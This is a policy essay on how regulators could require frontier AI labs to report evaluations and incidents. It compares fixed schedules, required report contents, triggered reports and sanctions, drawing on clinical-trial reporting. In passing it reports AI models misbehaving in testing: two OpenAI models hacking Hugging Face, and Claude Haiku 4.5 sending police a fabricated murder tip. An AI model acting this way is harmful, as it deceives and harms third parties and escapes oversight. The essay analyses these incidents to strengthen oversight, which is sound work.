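On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. The White House had reportedly asked for American testers to go first. According to Ruberry, the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

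Anthropic broke no British law, and AISI's only sanction was publicity. If the American request did influence the decision, Anthropic had voluntary arrangements with both governments and gave priority to the one with more power over it. The American government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, while Britain could offer only the prospect of a useful test.

AISI had also published its findings about Mythos 5's misconduct five weeks earlier. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Anthropic was retaliating, but an institute in this position must wonder whether it will lose access to the next model if it publishes awkward results. METR has acknowledged a similar worry, which a legal right of access would remove.

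### When the government drops the schedule

Governments, like labs, can fail to bind themselves. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of adversarial safety tests.

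In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. A company would have had to say whether it was carrying out a training run above a set size, or planned to within six months. The department could then have sent questions, including about safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would have come closer to a binding schedule than anything now in American law, because the government would have set the dates and companies would have had to start reporting before training began.

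President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. The department never finalised the rule. The new administration argued that the order held back private innovation. In North and Weingast's account, lenders trusted the English Crown more once it needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. An executive order offers no comparable assurance, because a president can revoke it alone.

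A statute is harder to repeal, but Congress can override state laws. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have displaced significant parts of them, according to Mowshowitz. If a law may not survive, labs have less reason to build the systems needed to comply with it, and regulators have less reason to start long cases under it.

### What happened with clinical trials

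Drug regulation has a binding deadline for disclosure, but nobody imposes the penalty for missing it. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, usually within a year of completing the trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone. The agency sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, more than 13 years after the reporting requirement became law.

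On-time reporting varied widely between sponsors. The odds that a company reported on time were about three times those for universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. For sponsors that ran many trials, the odds were almost 12 times those for sponsors that ran few. Large organisations have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, and they can easily correct a missed report. Frontier labs are more like these sponsors than like a hospital running its first trial, so a legal deadline might work better for them than the overall figure suggests. A regulator overseeing perhaps a dozen labs could also phone each one the day after its report was due.

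A drug company also has less to lose from reporting a typical trial result than a lab may have from disclosing an interim evaluation. Most trial results arrive after the important commercial decisions, whereas a bad evaluation could stop a release. The temptation to delay is greatest for the results a regulator most needs, and counting the reports that arrived on time would not show whether the late ones contained the worst results.

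DeVito and colleagues could produce their figures because the registry is public. Anyone can look up when a trial finished and whether its results have appeared, and researchers built a website that checks this automatically. Nobody outside Cal OES could check California's internal-use summaries this way, because they are confidential.

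## Fixed schedules and informative interim reports compared

Researchers could count late clinical-trial results because the law gave each result a due date. Lawmakers could also set due dates for reports on AI evaluations. They could also specify what a report must contain, or require one only when a particular event occurs.

A binding calendar is a disclosure schedule whose dates the lab cannot move, such as the first day of each quarter. A duty to inform requires every interim disclosure, whatever its date, to be an informative interim report, so the lab cannot comply by saying only that testing continues. A triggered report is due when a specified event occurs: a model crosses a capability threshold, training reaches a milestone, or an incident happens. A list of training milestones is also a disclosure schedule, but the lab controls when it reaches each one, so milestones behave much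 like the other triggers.

| Test | Binding calendar | Duty to inform | Triggered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider see a breach? | Yes, if the filing dates are public | Rarely, because the outsider would have to know what the lab found | Only if the outsider hears of the event some other way |
| Can the lab comply while telling nothing? | Yes, by reporting that testing continues | Not if the law lists what a report must contain | Yes, by arguing that the event falls outside the definition |
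| Can the lab time its tests to avoid reporting? | Yes, by finishing them just after a due date | Yes, by reporting seldom | Yes, by putting off the test that would show a threshold crossed |
| Does it keep pace with releases weeks apart? | Only if the dates are close together | Only if the lab reports often | Yes |
| Can the regulator absorb it? | Yes, since it knows when to expect reports | With enough specialists | Less easily, since reports arrive in clusters |
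| Does it expose secrets or dangerous details? | Hardly, if reports are brief | Most of the three | Sometimes, such as a security flaw nobody has fixed |

### What a calendar secures

An outsider can tell whether a lab has missed a deadline just by comparing the date the report was due with the date it arrived. A regulator could publish both dates without revealing anything about the model. The comparison also doesn't depend on whether the model counts as "frontier". Google and OpenAI used arguments of this kind to defend missing or late documents in 2025.

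Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues more broadly that annual framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports together create a continuous feedback loop, which a single check at release would not. A regulator that receives the same kind of report every quarter can also compare each one with the last.

A reporting date set by law can make the regulator better off than a plan chosen by a lab that gains from delay, because such a lab will choose a plan that leaves the regulator no better off than acting at once. But the date helps only if the report is informative enough. In the worked example, the regulator gets a payoff of 0.5 by acting at date 0, and waiting until date 1 reduces its payoff by 0.25. A report due at date 1 therefore helps only if it leaves the regulator more than 75% sure whether the model is dangerous. A report that leaves it 90% sure raises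 its payoff to 0.65, while a report that "testing continues" leaves it at even odds and lowers its payoff to 0.25.

This is the strongest objection to a fixed schedule, and it applies to California's quarterly summaries, which have no required contents. A lab's contract with an outside evaluator can have the same weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause, which lets the developer withdraw, may encourage labs to take part but also lets them keep adverse findings from the public, "reducing disclosure to a statement that the review occurred". A lab could meet a quarterly schedule by publishing only such statements.

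A lab can also plan its tests around the reporting dates. Suppose reports are due every 91 days and a biological-weapons test takes 21 days. A lab that starts the test ten days before a due date can truthfully report that testing continues. The test ends 11 days after the due date, and the regulator learns the result 80 days later, in the next report. If the lab had started 12 days sooner, the result would have been ready for the earlier report. Quarterly reports are also too infrequent for a lab that releases a model every six weeks. It will release two between reports, and the regulator may first read about a model after its successor has replaced it.

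### What informative reports add, and what they need

A regulator that receives informative reports throughout can act at any time on fairly recent evidence, which matters when events move as fast as they did after the launch of Fable 5.

Informative reports also reduce what a lab gains from further delay, because a regulator that already knows enough to act will stop waiting if the lab postpones.

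That deterrent depends on the regulator responding to what it learns. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, examined how often anyone responds to evaluation findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the labs' own published frameworks. They then searched the public record for responses.

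Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The study documented some use by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case.

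These figures probably overstate how often labs did nothing, because they count a lab as unresponsive if it fixed a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator. For most of the period, neither California nor the European Commission had the power to enforce duties on frontier labs. But the volume of evidence does not seem to have been the obstacle. The 449 reports averaged fewer than 11 a month, which a small specialist team could read.

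In the worked example, keeping to date 2 after the informative report at date 1 gives the lab 1.41. Postponing gives it 1 if the regulator acts at once and 1.73 if the regulator waits until date 3 regardless. Postponing is therefore worse for the lab only if the regulator would act at once more than about 43% of the time. Binding action followed one in 211 of the Belfer findings. The comparison is loose, because many of those findings may not have warranted a binding order, but a lab that expected a similar rate would lose little by postponing.

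The other serious objection is that "informative" is too vague to enforce. European rules already have a similar problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what this means in practice. A lab can therefore describe limited access as "appropriate", and it can describe a report that reveals little as "informative" in the same way.

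Lawmakers could not solve this by defining an informative report as one that changes what the regulator believes. Nobody else can observe that belief, and an honest report may hardly change it. In the earlier example, one clean test lowered the regulator's estimate of danger from 20% to about 3%. A second, independent clean test would lower it to about 0.3%. The lab would have hidden nothing, but this further drop would be unlikely to change any decision.

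A law could instead list what every report must contain: the model version, each test the lab has run since the last report, the number of attempts and successes, and any interim results from unfinished tests. A lab that left out an item would be in breach regardless of what the item would have shown. A regulator could prove an omission almost as easily as lateness, but only someone with access to the lab's records could tell whether the figures were true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

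Detailed reports can also expose trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving different readers different versions. The company and the body that oversees its evaluators would receive the full report, including confidential material. A business that uses the model would learn how it performed in that business's setting, without the developer's secrets. The public would get a formal statement of the evaluation's limits, overall result and weaknesses. This seems to suit interim reports, because the regulator, not the public, has to decide whether to keep waiting.

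### Two incidents that tested the triggers

Reports triggered by specific events keep pace with development better than reports on a fixed schedule, because each event sets its own deadline. They also save the regulator from reading about uneventful months. But the regulator can learn from the absence of a report only if the trigger catches most of the events that matter.

Suppose that, in the worked example, 80% of dangerous models would set off a trigger by date 1 and no safe model would. A regulator that waited until date 1 would then make the right decision 90% of the time and get a payoff of 0.65. If a narrower definition of the trigger caught only 40% of dangerous models, the regulator would be right 70% of the time and get 0.45, less than the 0.5 it could get by deciding at date 0. Waiting is worthwhile only if the trigger catches at least half of dangerous models.

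In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. It was the best-known incident of the year, but it did not trigger California's reporting requirement. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor made a mistake in vetoing his earlier bill and signing a narrower one.

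Even the European notification had limits. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of such incidents, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The public heard about this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

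The second incident took place on 18 July, but Anthropic did not notice it for more than two months. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions had forbidden destructive submissions but had not ruled out filling in forms. The tip went to spam and the police did not investigate it.

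The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report its model's fake murder tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). For most of that time, Anthropic did not know about the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic published its account 11 days later, on 9 October. That would have met a 15-day deadline counted from discovery, and a 72-hour deadline could have brought publication forward by only about eight days.

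A fixed schedule might have worked better here if it had set dates for searching the logs as well as for sending reports. A monthly search, if it caught the tip, would have done so by about 18 August, some six weeks sooner. But searches can miss things, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the January incident. They also depend on the logs being kept. If Anthropic had deleted its July logs by September, it could not have found the tip. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require labs to report safety incidents but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence labs must keep.

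A lab can avoid capability thresholds in a different way, because it usually decides when to run the test that would show a model has crossed one, and it may also decide where the threshold lies. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between its February and August 2026 Risk Reports. If crossing a threshold also requires a report to a regulator, the regulator should set the threshold and the test date.

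### What the 2026 proposals would strengthen

The recommendations in Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI would improve triggered reports most. The brief recommends that labs report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, a rule that would probably have covered both July cases. It also recommends that lawmakers specify what data labs must preserve and require better ways of tracing an action to the AI agent responsible. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had fixed it, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

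A wider trigger would produce more reports, and near misses could greatly outnumber incidents. Labs might respond by looking less hard for near misses. GovAI's proposal to pilot a safe harbour would partly address this by giving some legal protection to labs that report early and candidly.

Martino Lena's proposed public taxonomy would strengthen the duty to inform. The EU AI Office would keep a list of the steps in a model's life at which developers make judgement calls, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each step, the developer would record its decision and the principle behind it. For example, OpenAI found that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway and relied on its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Under the taxonomy, OpenAI could still do this, but it would have to record it as a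 choice, and the AI Office could compare it with other labs' decisions.

An empty entry would be easy to spot, so the duty to inform has some of the advantage of a fixed schedule. A vague entry would still be a problem because the proposal sets no standard for a good justification.

The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta reported, would expand what labs report to include how they use AI to develop new models, but it would not add a deadline. This information would help a regulator judge whether reports were still due often enough, because a lab whose research is speeding up may go through more models between reports. Lawmakers could also require a report when AI speeds up a lab's research by more than a set amount, although METR's investigation of Anthropic showed how uncertain estimates of that speedup are.

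Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must build up its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These priorities would strengthen triggered reports and independent checking. Their report, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also explains that lawmakers want evidence first because responding too early may entrench bad policies, although waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

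California has moved in a similar direction. In September, its *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside the large labs, checking the documents that labs file, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent cases of lost control. The officials' recommendations of 18 November, announced by the Governor of California, went further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and labs would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown would also let the state act on what it learned. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

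None of these proposals is mainly about firmer reporting dates. This is a little surprising, since the date is the easiest part of a reporting rule to enforce and the part that California most clearly leaves to the lab.

### One rule that combines them

A legislature could combine the designs in a rule that sets a minimum reporting schedule, specifies what reports must contain, requires independent checking and fixes the response to a missing report. Each part would address a failure that the others do not.

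Under a fixed schedule, a lab would have to report on the first of every month while it trains a frontier model or uses one internally, and again before each release. The fixed dates address the temptation to postpone reports. A dozen labs would send 144 monthly reports a year, or fewer than three a week, plus those before releases. The regulator would publish the date each report was due and the date it arrived, so that anyone could count the late ones. Labs could report more often, and they would still have to report serious incidents separately within days.

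The required contents address two problems, empty reports and tests timed to avoid disclosure. Suppose a lab begins a 21-day biological-weapons test on 19 February 2027, with 60 attempts planned. By 1 March, the model has succeeded in nine of 28 attempts. The lab's report must give those figures, so the lab gains much less by starting the test shortly before a due date. The report must also state which logs the lab has searched for incidents and how it searched them, since a lab cannot report an incident it has not found.

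A duty to report every test could lead a lab to run fewer tests, especially ones likely to go badly. The rule therefore needs a list of compulsory tests that the regulator keeps up to date. California's proposal for baseline standards set by the state could supply that list.

Independent checking addresses false reports, hidden tests and incidents the lab overlooked. In the February example, an evaluator with access to the logs could see whether the lab had made 28 attempts, or had made 40 and left out the worst 12. If the evaluator made unannounced visits at random times, averaging one a fortnight, the lab would have about a 12% chance of going a month without a visit.

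Few such checkers exist today. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared across several developers, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. California won't have a full system soon, since Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation.

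The fixed response addresses the weak penalties in current laws. Starting the day after a missed date, the lab could not release a new model or give more customers access to an existing one until it submitted the report. After 15 days, the regulator would suspend the model concerned. A lab with a good reason for being late could get one short extension, but only if it asked before the due date and sent the results it had, much as the EU's code already allows.

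Suspending the model would matter more to a large lab than a fine of $1 million. The lab in the earlier example earned $20 billion a year and stood to gain $100 million, or about $3.3 million a day, by withholding a bad result for a month. If the model brought in a quarter of the lab's revenue, a suspension would cost it almost $14 million a day. The response to a missing report must also be at least as costly to the lab as the response to a bad one. If a bad result would probably lead to a suspension and a missing report only to a fine, the lab would withhold the bad result and pay the fine.

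The regulator may be reluctant to carry out the threat. Once hospitals or cyberdefenders depend on a model, they will complain to officials within hours of a suspension, and granting the lab another week will look sensible each time. This is partly why the milder freeze on new releases comes first, since existing customers would hardly notice it. The Food and Drug Administration had to decide to start each case against a late sponsor, and it left its power to fine them unused for years. Under the combined rule, the freeze would start automatically by statute, and officials who wanted to lift it early would have to publish their reasons.
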